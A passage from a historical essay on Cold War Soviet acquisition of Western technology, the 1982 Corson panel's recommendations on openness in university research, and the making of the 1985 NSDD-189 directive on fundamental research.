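The 70 percent also describes who collected the technology, not how they got it. Inman said that the intelligence services used open methods as well as secret ones. A KGB officer who ordered an unclassified government report by mail would presumably count toward the 70 percent, and an exchange student working for the KGB might too. The 70 percent could therefore include some losses from open science. They probably make up little of it, since the CIA's secret version attributed the "overwhelming share" to clandestine acquisition and illegal trade.

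### The Farewell papers

In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave France detailed information on how the Soviet Union chose, paid for and obtained Western technology. The public first saw much of it in 1985, when the Office of the Secretary of Defense published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, an update of the CIA's public report. The Farewell papers were better evidence than the earlier estimates because they contained the Soviets' own records of what they had received.

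Soviet weapons designers in 12 industries asked for particular Western documents or pieces of equipment. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, turned their requests into a list of requirements, which it assigned to collectors, mainly the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) and their East European partners. The commission had about half a billion rubles a year to spend, or roughly $1.4 billion. At the end of each year it reported how many requirements the collectors had met and how much money this had saved.

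One requirement from the early 1980s was for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors obtained it, and Soviet engineers copied its design. Soviet engineers also copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor and kept the American part number in the name of their version.

Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies report on export controls, puts this at about half the total. The Pentagon reported that the collectors met about a third of requirements each year, fully or partly. Both figures could be right if some requirements took several years to meet.

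Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60 to 70 percent of the 3,500 requirements. This is close to Inman's estimate but may not independently confirm it, because Western governments had the papers before he testified. The Soviets considered only 5 to 10 percent of the fulfilled requirements among the most significant for their military research, and intelligence services met about 90 percent of those.

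The 1987 panel also reported that, by the Soviets' own estimate, about 70 percent of the items they acquired were subject to Western export controls. This measures the legal status of the items, regardless of who obtained them, so it does not support Inman's figure. The Pentagon had been more cautious, applying its figure only to the most significant items and saying that these were "probably" export-controlled, embargoed, classified or under some other Western control. According to the 1987 panel, the share of items under export controls was much the same from 1981 to 1985 as in the previous five years, when Western controls had been looser.

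The 1987 panel pointed out that the officials who wrote the records may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, though it thought these estimates conservative. According to the Soviets, documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development. But much of what they collected was useless to them. Of the more than 400,000 technical documents they received between 1976 and 1980, they used about 20 percent to improve military equipment.

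### Universities and conferences in the 1985 update

The Pentagon named academic institutions among the Soviet targets, along with defense contractors, manufacturers, trading firms and electronic databases. It published a list of some American universities the Soviets had identified as sources of applied technology they needed, and compared what the Soviets wanted from these universities with the number of scientists visiting from the Soviet bloc. This is good evidence that the Soviets were trying to get technology from universities, as the Corson panel had already accepted.

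A 1985 Pentagon table of about 30 Soviet acquisitions includes documents that the GRU obtained from an international radar conference. The Pentagon linked them to a Soviet radar for detecting aircraft. The Corson panel had found no case like this three years earlier. The Pentagon did not explain in the table whether the documents were published proceedings or how much they contributed to the radar. Still, after 1985 it was no longer safe to say that open science had never contributed to a Soviet weapon.

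The same table includes bubble memory, the subject of the conference that the Commerce Department had disrupted in 1980. The Soviets were using the technology in tactical missiles. The Pentagon attributed the acquisition to unspecified "others," so the entry is not evidence for or against the Commerce Department's decision to keep Communist scientists out of the meeting.

The Pentagon was surprised that the State Committee for Science and Technology, which arranged many of the Soviet Union's scientific agreements with the West, was the third-largest collector of Western technology. Yet the committee and its associates supplied only about 5 percent of the acquisitions that the Soviets considered most significant. The committee also dealt with high-technology companies, so not all of that 5 percent came from universities.

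The Pentagon's assessment of Soviet weakness also fits the Corson panel's finding. The Pentagon concluded that the Soviets had trouble designing, testing and integrating advanced military systems, "not in basic research and applied science." Most Soviet technology requirements appeared to be for hardware alone. The Pentagon therefore argued that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting the know-how behind them. This departed from the Bucy report, which had given know-how much higher priority than most finished products.

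### The 1987 panel's ranking

Senior Western intelligence officials told the 1987 panel that espionage was the most valuable channel for the Soviet military. They ranked diversion, the illegal shipment of unclassified but controlled goods, second. Uncontrolled technology, which would include open science, ranked third. In one case of diversion, the West German dealer Richard Mueller used front companies in South Africa and West Germany to buy seven large American VAX computers for the Soviet Union in 1983. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some got through.

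The panel agreed that espionage mattered most, but concluded that Soviet successes in espionage could not justify changing the controls on dual-use products. Export controls do little against spies because spies do not apply for licenses. The same reasoning applies to much of the argument of the early 1980s. The Bell case, for example, is little help in deciding whether a university should need a license to receive a visitor.

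The 1987 panel also found that intelligence agencies could rarely say with confidence that Western dual-use technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet military development. The Pentagon had made a stronger claim, writing that the West was "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup." The panel judged that the Soviet Union was about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use fields and was not catching up. Reliance on outdated Western equipment may have helped keep it behind. The gap was often much smaller in fielded weapons, because the Soviet military had first claim on the country's best technology.

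The panel was studying export controls and did not examine universities separately. It asked the intelligence agencies to distinguish more carefully between espionage, diversion and open acquisition, so the agencies were evidently still not doing this well five years after Inman's testimony.

### Officials' objections

Intelligence officials expected losses through scientists to grow, though they did not claim that scientists had been responsible for much of the loss so far. Inman told the Senate that since the late 1970s the Soviet bloc's intelligence services had focused more on new technologies from universities and research centers. At a House hearing, he predicted that the Soviets would rely more on sources other than espionage as the government stopped more of their spying, according to the press report *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology*. Representative Albert Gore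 Jr. answered that the United States should not take even a first step toward the closed society that made Soviet research "so pitiful."

The Corson panel thought it was too early to forecast. It doubted that more Soviet interest in basic science would necessarily harm the United States, since the benefits would take a long time to arrive and the Soviets could probably get the same science elsewhere. It also noted that the other channels were far from closed. Later evidence gives the panel some support. In the early 1980s the Soviet list of requirements was growing by about 15 percent a year, and intelligence services were still supplying nearly all the most valuable items, so the Soviets had not been forced to depend on universities, though they may have become more interested in them.

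Another objection was that the channels worked together. Inman told the senators that the Soviets did a "vacuum cleaning" of public sources to choose better targets for espionage. A paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made a similar argument about exchanges. It argued that the volume of American journals made it hard for Soviet officials to tell which lines of research were promising and which people were worth watching. Scientists who worked among Americans could tell them, which could help them plan later thefts.

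If this was right, the percentages understated the role of open science, because a theft would count as espionage even if a conference had led the thieves to the target. Nobody had measured how often this happened. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander 1982), a RAND Corporation study for the Corson panel, gives the argument some support. Arthur Alexander wrote that knowing who is doing what, and which approaches have failed, is especially useful to a country that is behind. However, he thought this knowledge was as hard to control as scientific theory, because it is available from so many sources.

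Deutch and colleagues doubted that the large number of people processing open literature did much to speed up technology transfer. Alexander also wrote that secrecy and barriers between institutions kept information from spreading within the Soviet system, and that weapons designers had strong reasons to avoid untried technology. But he noted that civilian scientists had been doing much more military work since the 1960s. Counts based on émigré scientists' accounts suggested that almost half the research institutes in the Soviet Academy of Sciences had taken part. Contact with Soviet scientists was therefore more likely to help the Soviet military than it had been 20 years earlier.

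### The problem of know-how

The Corson panel's finding is most open to doubt for know-how, because the available evidence was least likely to show its loss. One of the intelligence agencies' main concerns was that visitors would pick up know-how during long stays in American laboratories.

The Farewell papers count documents and equipment, but a visitor who spent a year in an American laboratory might take home only a skill, such as how to grow purer crystals. Intelligence agencies could sometimes find a copied chip in a Soviet weapon, but they had no comparable way to recognize a skill. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that, as far as it could determine, nobody had systematically tried to measure the value of what exchange students took home. It added that the Soviet "students" were usually experienced engineers, scientists and research managers. Since about 1972 they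 had concentrated on semiconductors, computers and other applied fields.

Official reviews of exchange proposals give a rough idea of where the risk was. Deutch and colleagues reported that the Committee on Exchanges formally reviewed only about 7 percent of the programs it screened and judged that about a third of those, roughly 2 percent of the total, posed significant problems. The CIA's public report gives a much higher figure for the International Research and Exchanges Board's program for graduate students and young faculty. In each of the previous two years, reviewers had found more than a third of its 50 proposals completely unacceptable. These percentages reflect what officials feared before the visits, not actual losses. They suggest that the concern was concentrated in a small number of exchanges, including some that would have let visitors work in American laboratories.

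A single visitor could probably take home only part of what a Soviet factory needed. Alexander described Soviet institutes ordered to copy foreign devices, from the B-29 bomber to integrated circuits. The work usually took years, and the people involved complained that it set back their own research by almost as long. The 1987 panel pointed out that American companies needed considerable time and care to duplicate a product at their own foreign subsidiaries, even with full access to the equipment and manufacturing details.

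The case that open science did little harm is therefore fairly strong for published research and weaker for long stays in laboratories working on applied technology. Alexander thought the government could control know-how more easily than theory, because passing on know-how often takes personal contact and deliberate effort. Officials seldom had to stop an exchange altogether. According to Deutch and colleagues, they usually suggested changes to a visitor's program or itinerary, and the visit went ahead.

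## What the Corson panel recommended

The Defense Department, whose officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication, helped pay for the Corson report. The other sponsors were the National Science Foundation, the AAAS, the American Chemical Society, the American Geophysical Union and the National Academy of Sciences, which used grants from private foundations.

Accounts differ on whose idea the study was. In his preface for the National Academies, Corson traced it to discussions between Academy and Defense Department officials in March 1982. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007), the Defense Department and the NSF asked for the study. In *Remarks for the NAS/CSIS Meeting on “Scientific Openness and National Security”* (2003), Wallerstein recalled that the Academies' presidents set up the panel because university leaders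 were alarmed by calls to exclude foreigners from sensitive research.

Several of the panel's 19 members had held senior national security posts. Samuel Phillips had directed the NSA, William Perry had been the Pentagon's research chief, and John Deutch had been under secretary of energy. Four members, including Phillips, were executives of high-technology companies. A majority of 12 worked at universities or had retired from them, though Deutch and several others in this group had also worked for the government. No member was a serving defense or intelligence official, but the agencies sent liaison representatives, including Stephen Bryen of the Pentagon.

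The panel held three two-day meetings in Washington. Besides intelligence officials, it heard from William Carey of the AAAS, Representative Albert Gore Jr. and the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Martin Hellman. Its instructions listed cryptology, very high speed integrated circuits and artificial intelligence as possible fields to examine. The panel had finished deliberating by the time the Pentagon intervened in San Diego that August, so it covered the incident only in a footnote. The report was ready by the end of September, and Corson later wrote that the panel was unanimous.

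The panel concentrated on the Soviet Union and on university research, especially research funded by the government. It did not study how to treat multinational companies with laboratories and subsidiaries abroad. Corson thought that for many people this might be the most important question, and that a group with different members should take it up.

### Security by accomplishment

The panel contrasted two ways for a country to protect its lead in technology. The panel used "security through secrecy" for keeping knowledge from rivals, and "security by accomplishment" for continuing to produce new technology faster than they do. It preferred security by accomplishment and based its argument on five premises.

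The Corson report started from the premise that American military and economic strength depended on scientific and technical achievement. In World War II, scientists developed radar just in time to help defend Britain, then kept ahead of enemy countermeasures with microwave radar. In the early 1950s, the free spread of information about transistors helped the United States take a commanding lead in electronics and computers.

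Radar is good evidence that scientists can decide a war, but because the wartime work was secret, it doesn't show that they need openness to do so. Radar's postwar history fits the panel's argument better. According to Wallerstein, the government released MIT's microwave research after the war, which greatly benefited universities and industry in the United States and abroad, including in the Soviet Union.

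The panel's next premise was that science advances faster when scientists communicate freely. They can catch one another's errors and avoid repeating work, and a method from one field sometimes solves a problem in another. The panel noted that Americans wrote only about 37 percent of the articles in more than 2,000 leading journals, and 21 percent of those in chemistry. These figures show how much Americans could gain from other countries' openness, but they don't show that other countries would close their journals if the United States restricted its own.

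The panel also expected restrictions to drive good researchers and students away from the fields most relevant to the military. Universities did more than half of the country's basic research and trained almost all its scientists and engineers, so the loss would eventually hurt industry and the armed forces too.

Companies had similar concerns. In *A Study of the Responses of Industry to a Letter of Inquiry* (1982), Edward Ginzton, a panel member and chairman of the instrument maker Varian, summarized 11 letters to the panel, most of them from leaders of large technology companies. All the writers said or implied that restricting scientific information would make their companies less innovative and competitive, and nearly all accepted restrictions on military information. Ginzton warned that the sample was heavily biased toward very large companies, and pointed out that the panel had asked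 about the effects of tightening controls but not of relaxing them.

The third premise was that restricting open science would do little to slow the Soviet military. The panel had found no documented case of serious loss through open scientific communication, and basic research might take 10 to 20 years to lead to an application.

The fourth was that controls could not keep most scientific knowledge secret for long. The United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of all technology, and other scientists would eventually make the same discoveries. The panel used the atomic bomb as an example. Even without Soviet spies, trained scientists could have made informed guesses about the bomb from existing theory and from the radioactivity it produced. Building one would have been much harder, but they would have known it was possible.

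The last premise was that the United States could turn new knowledge into products faster than the Soviet Union could. If engineers in both countries read the same paper and the Americans use it sooner, publication can leave the United States ahead. The argument for openness depends heavily on this premise, because otherwise publication might help the Soviet Union just as much. But in a footnote, the panel mentioned an argument that the Soviets redesigned their weapons more often, which gave them more chances to add new technology. The panel had not been able to explore this and said that it deserved study.

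In 1987, a National Academies panel judged that the Soviet Union was not catching up in most dual-use fields, which gives the premise some support.

From these premises the panel concluded that openness was the best way to protect national security in the long run, even though some new findings would reach the Soviet Union. Apart from any technological race, it thought even a small step toward censorship would do serious harm, because democracy needs informed voters and secrecy erodes their trust in government.

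### The four criteria

The panel divided university research into three classes. It did not propose leaving all of it unrestricted, because the argument for openness was weaker for know-how.

The panel recommended no limits on access or communication for by far the largest class of research, whether basic or applied. At the other extreme, it recommended that the government consider classifying research that would clearly lead to military products in a short time. Each university could decide whether to accept such work and whether to do it off campus.

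The panel also described a small gray area between open and classified research, where work was sensitive but not suitable for classification. It expected to find such work in a handful of fields where discoveries quickly led to applications. Its main example was one part of microelectronics, where campus research could merge directly into manufacturing.

The panel wanted no restriction of any kind on university research unless the work involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

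- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science takes only a short time to reach application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production processes.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other friendly countries that could supply the information protect it equally well.

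The panel recommended leaving research unrestricted if it failed any one of these criteria. It gave two examples. Research on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins used in medicine, was moving quickly, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. The science behind aerodynamic design was important to the military, but the field was mature and changed too slowly to give the Soviets much in the near term.

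Whether research in a field should be restricted can depend on who the adversary is. By 2003, Wallerstein considered biology the main science in which information and know-how could directly help terrorists. He thought some research relevant to biological weapons should be delayed modestly for security review before publication.

The criteria also leave room for judgment. The panel did not say how many years counted as "near-term" or how large an advantage counted as "significant." It admitted that it could not define the gray area precisely, and it left the government to specify which technical fields needed controls.

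### What the government could require in gray areas

For gray-area research, the panel recommended allowing the government only two restrictions, both set out in a written agreement with the university. It did not want officials to apply the EAR or ITAR to government-funded work in these areas. A contract would warn researchers in advance that their project might be sensitive, and the university and the government could negotiate the terms.

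One restriction the panel permitted was barring citizens of designated countries from taking part in a project, though they could still enroll in any course and enter any university building. The panel thought the danger came from a visitor's long involvement in a research program rather than from briefly seeing the equipment. These terms were much looser than the ones the State Department had set for the Soviet robotics expert N. V. Umnov.

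Barring someone from one project would achieve little if the same person could join a similar one in another laboratory. The panel therefore said the government could ask a university to report any attempts it learned of by the designated visitors to join such work, whoever paid for it. The university would not have to monitor the visitors. The panel recognized that some universities would still find these requests objectionable.

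The other permitted restriction was prepublication review. Researchers would send certain manuscripts to their federal contract officer when they submitted them to the publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them, and the university would keep the right to publish. This made the review milder than the one the Defense Science Board task force had proposed in January 1982.

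In practice the author would not have been entirely free to refuse. The government could still classify research it had funded, and Corson called it "a powerful negotiator" because it could cancel the contract. The threat of losing a grant might persuade a professor to accept changes that the agency had no power to order.

The panel also wanted the government to keep regular counts of these restrictions. It found that agencies lacked adequate figures on how often they refused exchange visits, applied export rules to research results or classified a project unexpectedly. Without them, officials could not tell whether the gray area was staying small.

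### A chip process and a theorem

Suppose a university laboratory with a Pentagon contract is developing a way to etch finer circuits on silicon chips, including a recipe of temperatures, gases and timings that makes the process reliable. The project meets the criterion on speed because microelectronics is developing rapidly and a factory could use the recipe soon. It also meets the criterion on military or process-related use, since chips are dual-use and the research is about production.

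The remaining criteria depend on facts that the professor may not have. The recipe could give Soviet factories a significant advantage within a few years if they already have suitable equipment but cannot make it work well. If they lack the equipment, it may give them nothing they can use soon. American restrictions would achieve little if a Swiss company has already published the same steps. Switzerland was outside COCOM, the group through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls.

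If the project meets all four criteria and officials decide not to classify it, it falls in the gray area. The contract could then bar a visiting Soviet engineer from the research team, but not from the building or a course on semiconductors. When the professor finishes a paper, the contract officer can suggest leaving out the gas mixture, but the professor can refuse.

Suppose a physicist in the same building develops a new theory of how electrons move through very thin layers of silicon. The theory might lead to better chips in 15 years, but it has no identifiable military use yet and includes no manufacturing instructions. It does not meet the criteria on speed and on military or process-related use, so the physicist can publish it and discuss it with Soviet visitors.

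Even a theoretical result can meet the criteria. Suppose a mathematician finds a fast way to factor very large numbers, which would break RSA encryption. A programmer could put this to use almost immediately, and an intelligence service could read messages protected by RSA. The result could meet all four criteria if adversaries relied on it to read important American messages and nobody else had found it. The method might also fit in a short paper, so a rule against joining the project would offer little protection once the paper was published.

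If the government had funded the mathematician, it could ask for review under the contract or classify the result. Without a contract, it would have to rely on a voluntary arrangement like the one for cryptography.

### Export rules, the technologies list and voluntary review

The panel wanted most scientific information to be exempt from export licensing. It proposed exempting any unclassified information available in the United States, including from lectures, seminars and conferences as well as print. The panel thought such information was bound to reach other countries. It also proposed exempting information not "directly and significantly" connected with technology critical to national security. The remaining rules would apply equally to universities and industry.

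The National Academies panel recognized that the exemption for domestically available information could let someone release sensitive work that was not under a government contract. It thought the risk was small because companies had commercial reasons to protect their discoveries and most research of near-term military value was done under government contracts. The panel also expected researchers to cooperate if officials explained a genuine concern. This expectation was optimistic, since Corson himself believed that some cryptographers had declined to join the voluntary system.

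The panel advised cutting the Militarily Critical Technologies List drastically. The draft list included samarium cobalt, a material for magnets, and techniques for mass-producing microwave tubes. Both had military uses but were also common in commercial manufacturing in several parts of the world. Corson explained that the list's compilers had taken military systems apart to see what went into them. He thought they had done this very well, but the result was a list of nearly everything the military used.

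The panel proposed removing four kinds of entry:

- science and technology that would not significantly improve Soviet defenses in the near term;
- science behind mature, slowly changing technologies;
- science behind dual-use technologies that did not involve production processes;
- components of sensitive military devices that were not sensitive themselves.

If the government wanted to restrict something for economic or diplomatic reasons, the panel thought it should do so separately from this list.

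The panel shared Wallerstein's doubt that the cryptographers' voluntary review system would work in most other fields. Besides the field's small size and the NSA's expertise, it pointed out that cryptographers could see the military implications of their own work. The panel was willing to consider the same system for any other field that met these conditions.

Several other recommendations concerned Soviet visitors. The panel wanted the American and Soviet academies each to choose at least half of the scientists they received, instead of accepting whomever the other side sent. It also wanted to exclude militarily sensitive fields from the exchange program for graduate students and young faculty. These changes would apply before a visitor arrived, when officials could still change a program without asking a university to restrict anyone on campus.

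The panel recommended a further study of technology transfer to the Third World, including the risk that it would help more countries build nuclear weapons. It also found American policy toward China inconsistent. The government was encouraging Chinese students to come, and about 6,000 were already studying in the United States, but State Department officials had asked some universities to report on the students' research.

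### The origin of "few high walls"

Later writers often sum up the Corson report as advice to build high walls around a few narrow areas, a description the National Academies panel did not use in its executive summary or its chapters of conclusions and recommendations. The only wall in those chapters is a "figurative wall" that secret research would create inside a university, which the panel considered a danger.

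Corson described the report in *Physics Today* in February 1983, four months after it appeared. Discussing the technologies list, he wrote that the panel's general suggestion was "to build high walls around narrow areas that are clearly defined," an image he may not have invented. He added that he had little hope of getting such a list soon.

The idea predated the Corson report. In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, had recommended classifying much less information and keeping it secret for a shorter time. The Bucy report had also recommended concentrating controls on know-how.

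A similar, more recent idea is "small yard, high fence," the Biden administration's phrase for its controls on technology going to China. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that since 2022 the controls have expanded from a narrow set of critical technologies to large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries. The Corson panel made a similar complaint about the Militarily Critical Technologies List. But the newer phrase mainly concerns exports of goods and technology, whereas the panel mostly wanted to protect scientific communication.

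### Objections to the report

Harold Shapiro, a panel member and the president of the University of Michigan, added his own comment. He agreed with all the recommendations but noted that the panel had taken the broad outlines of American defense policy as given, including the general attitude toward using classification to restrict science. He thought this starting point was "not self-evident" because of nuclear weapons and changing economic and scientific relations between countries. He did not propose an alternative and accepted that the question was beyond the scope of the report.

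Officials had argued for stricter controls before the National Academies panel reported. In March 1982, Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, described the KGB's collection network as a "gigantic vacuum cleaner." He thought the KGB exploited several American weaknesses, including the open press and academics' desire to "jealously preserve" their freedom from government regulation. He also asked what harm the country would suffer if it could not protect its secrets. The panel quoted him at length.

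Officials who thought like Brady would have found the panel's criteria hard to meet. The criteria required the government to expect a significant Soviet gain in the near term, although it had little evidence about how the Soviets used what they learned. They would also leave research with distant military uses unprotected, which mattered because Deutch and colleagues had warned that the Soviets might put more effort into acquiring technology with long-term applications. The panel answered that nobody could tell which basic research would matter in 20 years, so officials would have to restrict large areas of science to catch the few important results.

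Some academics had the opposite worry. In *Behind Closed Doors* (1982), an October opinion piece, the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson welcomed the panel's defense of openness but thought some of the recommendations went further than many scientists would normally accept. It saw these as concessions meant to prevent harsher restrictions.

The gray area was the panel's obvious concession to the government. The five university presidents had objected in 1981 to restrictions on unclassified work, but the panel would allow the government to exclude some foreigners from unclassified projects and to review papers before publication. NSDD-189 later left out this middle category.

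Wallerstein was less sympathetic to the universities. In 2003, he said that since the Cold War they had "sought to have it both ways" by taking large amounts of public research money while resisting codes of conduct and other efforts to address how foreign students might use their training in their home countries.

Corson himself worried about how officials would apply the recommendations. He feared that contract officers would add unnecessary restrictions to protect themselves. In his example, a research manager at one Pentagon agency approves a project, but an official at an Air Force base writes the contract and adds restrictions. Corson suggested setting policy at the highest level and training contract officers, but wrote that beyond that he did not know how to deal with the problem.

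## How the 1985 directive was made and what it says

No agency had to follow the Corson report's advice. In December 1982 Reagan ordered a study of how to control sensitive unclassified research without interfering with legitimate science. Seven departments took part, along with the CIA, NASA, the NSF and the General Services Administration. According to Physics Today, the group met up to three times a week from January, often for seven or eight hours at a time, and wrote seven drafts. It did not fully agree on any of them and disbanded in late February.

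Reagan then signed an order for a broader study that also covered research the government had not funded. The study group had until the end of 1983 to send him a policy, but he did not sign one until September 1985. In the meantime, the Pentagon tried to write its own rules.

### The Pentagon's drafts

Two Pentagon offices disagreed about those rules. Richard DeLauer ran research and engineering and dealt regularly with universities. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary for international security policy, wanted tighter control of technology. At the end of 1982, Perle took charge of a new panel on technology transfer. In January 1983, the department also formed a steering committee with subcommittees on research contracts, visas, emerging technologies, conferences and the publication of papers.

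Fogleman and Viator (1990), in *The Critical Technologies Approach*, follow the committee's recommendations through to Directive 2040.2, which the Defense Department issued in January 1984. The directive relied on the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which the Corson panel had wanted to cut drastically. The department also drew up a second list of technologies that had not yet emerged from basic research. Fogleman and Viator could not see how anyone would distinguish these from basic science. DeLauer's office had refused to approve the directive unless the office kept the final say on arms export licenses, but Perle's side won.

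DeLauer had more success with the universities. He and Donald Kennedy, the president of Stanford, led the DOD-University Forum, a group of Pentagon officials, university presidents and heads of academic associations. In April 1983 the forum endorsed a report, based on the Corson panel's principles, that called for research contracts to spell out any restrictions. The report acknowledged that this system would work only if researchers were willing to hold back truly sensitive information.

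The Pentagon went further in the draft it showed universities on March 22, 1984. Physics Today's *Pentagon lowers heat on science secrecy* describes three levels of review for papers from research the Pentagon funded:

- For work that was not sensitive, researchers would send the Pentagon a copy when they submitted the paper to a journal.
- For sensitive basic research, they would send it 60 days before submission. The Pentagon could ask for changes but could not stop publication.
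- For sensitive applied research, they would send it 90 days before submission, and the Pentagon could change the paper or block it.

Unlike the review the Corson panel had recommended, this one would have delayed submission and given the Pentagon a veto over unclassified applied research. Fogleman and Viator write that the Pentagon could also have blocked sensitive basic research, but Physics Today and The Harvard Crimson's *Gagging Research* reported in 1984 that the review of such research would be advisory.

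Pentagon officials considered less than 1 percent of the basic research they funded to be sensitive, but contract and program officers would have decided which projects those were. Leo Young, the department's director of research, admitted that these officers might not understand the subtleties of the research. He said the Militarily Critical Technologies List was their "bible" in most circumstances. The department also wanted to keep foreigners out of sensitive projects, though Young conceded that nobody could easily prevent technical conversations in hallways and dining rooms.

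In April the presidents of Stanford, Caltech and MIT wrote to DeLauer and to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, warning that their universities could not accept contracts requiring government approval of publication. All three universities were among the ten that received the most Pentagon research money, and they already turned down contracts for classified work on campus, so the warning was credible.

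### The switch to classify or leave open

DeLauer agreed with the presidents. At the forum's April meeting, his deputy, Edith Martin, fiercely defended the "sensitive" category, but DeLauer called restricting unclassified research "crazy." He thought "sensitive" was so vague that contract officers would apply it to far too many projects.

A month later, on May 24, 1984, Martin told a House hearing that the Pentagon was giving up the category. She read a short statement that surprised even some of her colleagues. Classification would be the mechanism for controlling fundamental research at universities and federal laboratories, and agencies could not restrict the conduct of research they had not classified. Physics Today gave Keyworth most of the credit, because he had decided that it was time for the Pentagon to "fish or cut bait."

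The new rule was easier to administer. Officials would use existing procedures to decide whether to classify a project, and researchers would usually know the decision before they signed. Young called the Corson panel's criteria for gray areas "excellent conceptually" but impractical because they left too much to contract officers, which Corson had also feared in 1983.

Corson testified at the same hearing that agencies were extending the idea of gray areas to more and more fields. If this continued, he said, the only workable choice might be between completely open and classified research. Even then, universities would probably abandon fields the government classified, and officials who still worried about leaks would turn to export regulations, "with unfortunate consequences." Paul Gray, the president of MIT, was sorry to lose the panel's proposal, which he considered "a workable middle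 ground." Physics Today pointed out that in the worst case the Pentagon might classify more research than before, since it had given up its milder option.

The Pentagon issued the policy in a memorandum on October 1, 1984. Applied research could still be restricted in rare cases, if the university had agreed to the restrictions in the contract. Extending the policy to the whole government took almost another year. DeLauer, who left the Pentagon in November 1984, had argued with Perle "for the better part of a year" over the wording of a presidential directive. He was "jubilant" at the result, according to Physics Today's *Reagan issues order on science secrecy*.

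Four days before Reagan signed the directive, even Perle was telling reporters that significant restrictions on unclassified material would harm America's own scientific and technical work. He hoped that publicity about Soviet collection would make scientists more careful about what they published.

### The directive clause by clause

Reagan signed NSDD-189 on September 21, 1985, and the White House announced the policy six days later. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), is about a page long.

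The directive applies to information from federally funded fundamental research "at colleges, universities, and laboratories." It therefore covers a professor with an NSF grant but not one whose only sponsor is a company. It is less clear whether it covers a company doing research under a federal contract. Martin's 1984 statement had referred to "Federal laboratories," but the final policy refers only to "laboratories." Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, read this broadly, writing in the Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* that open, nonproprietary research in corporate laboratories qualified in principle. But according to *Controls on Sensitive Research*, the policy did not formally settle whether the same standard applied to industrial contract work or to research by the government's own employees.

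The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering with results that "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community." It excludes proprietary research, such as a theorem that a company keeps as a trade secret, and industrial development, design, production and product use. The definition depends on what researchers normally do with their results, and the work does not have to be theoretical. For example, a university study of alloys for turbine blades can qualify if the researchers plan to publish.

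Stephen Gould of the AAAS noted that scientists had seldom used the term "fundamental research" before the draft of May 1984. The definition is partly circular. It excludes work whose results are ordinarily restricted "for proprietary or national security reasons," so an agency that wanted to restrict a project could argue that the project had never been fundamental research.

The policy is that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." Martin's statement did not include that phrase, which has little force by itself because the policy includes no test of when openness stops being possible. But the final policy is stronger than hers in one respect, because it protects the "reporting" of research as well as its conduct. Many of the disputes since 1977 had been about reporting.

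Under the directive, agencies must use classification when national security requires control. A program officer who thinks a paper on lasers is dangerous therefore has to persuade someone with the authority to classify it, which is harder than marking it "sensitive." Reagan had made classification easier in 1982, however. President Carter's 1978 order had required officials to choose the less restrictive option when they had reasonable doubt, while Reagan's order required officials in doubt to protect the information as if it were classified. Harvard vice president John Shattuck criticized this change in a 1984 report on federal restrictions. A White House official told Physics Today that there was no evidence of the overclassification people feared.

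Before awarding a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, each agency must decide whether to classify the research. This lets a university turn down secret work before its students and staff have started on it. But agencies must also periodically review existing awards for potential classification, so a project that begins in the open can become secret later. A Pentagon official, Colonel Donald Carter, called this "a very, very remote possibility." Fogleman and Viator concluded in 1990 that his assurance had not proved reliable, citing a 1988 study cowritten by Shattuck on agencies' tendency to classify research already in progress.

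### The exception for statutes

The directive ends by banning restrictions on the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes." Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, drew attention to this exception in a memorandum he sent to agency heads with the directive, writing that agencies could still control unclassified information under laws Congress had passed for that purpose.

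Physics Today identified four such laws. The Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act covered fairly specific subjects. The Arms Export Control Act and the Export Administration Act were much broader because they were the basis for the ITAR and the EAR, which officials had used against the bubble memory conference in 1980 and the San Diego papers in 1982. On a literal reading of the directive, officials could have done so again as soon as Reagan signed it.

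For this reason *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the exception a loophole. It also criticized McFarlane's memorandum for not mentioning the need for scientific openness or for caution in controlling unclassified information. A staff member of the House science committee told Physics Today that it was preposterous to expect the Pentagon's "hawks" to let militarily useful research flow freely to the Soviet bloc.

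Some exception of this kind was unavoidable, because a president cannot repeal a statute by directive. Information about nuclear weapons would have stayed secret under the Atomic Energy Act whatever Reagan signed. The critics had a better case on the export laws. Congress lets the executive branch set many details of export control by regulation, so Reagan could have used the directive to order the Commerce and State departments to exempt fundamental research, but he did not.

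Congress could also add to the applicable statutes. The defense authorization act for 1984 let the Pentagon refuse Freedom of Information requests for unclassified technical data under export controls. Physics Today reported that the Pentagon also relied on 1984 defense legislation when it restricted scientific meetings in 1985.

In the directive's background section, the White House cited the Corson panel's finding that universities and open communication of fundamental research had been only "a minor contributor" to Soviet gains. It added that the problem might grow as government, universities and industry worked together more closely. The policy itself differs from the panel's recommendations in several ways:

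| | Corson report | NSDD-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Most university research | Unrestricted | Unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" |
| Gray areas | Limited contract restrictions if work meets four criteria | No such category |
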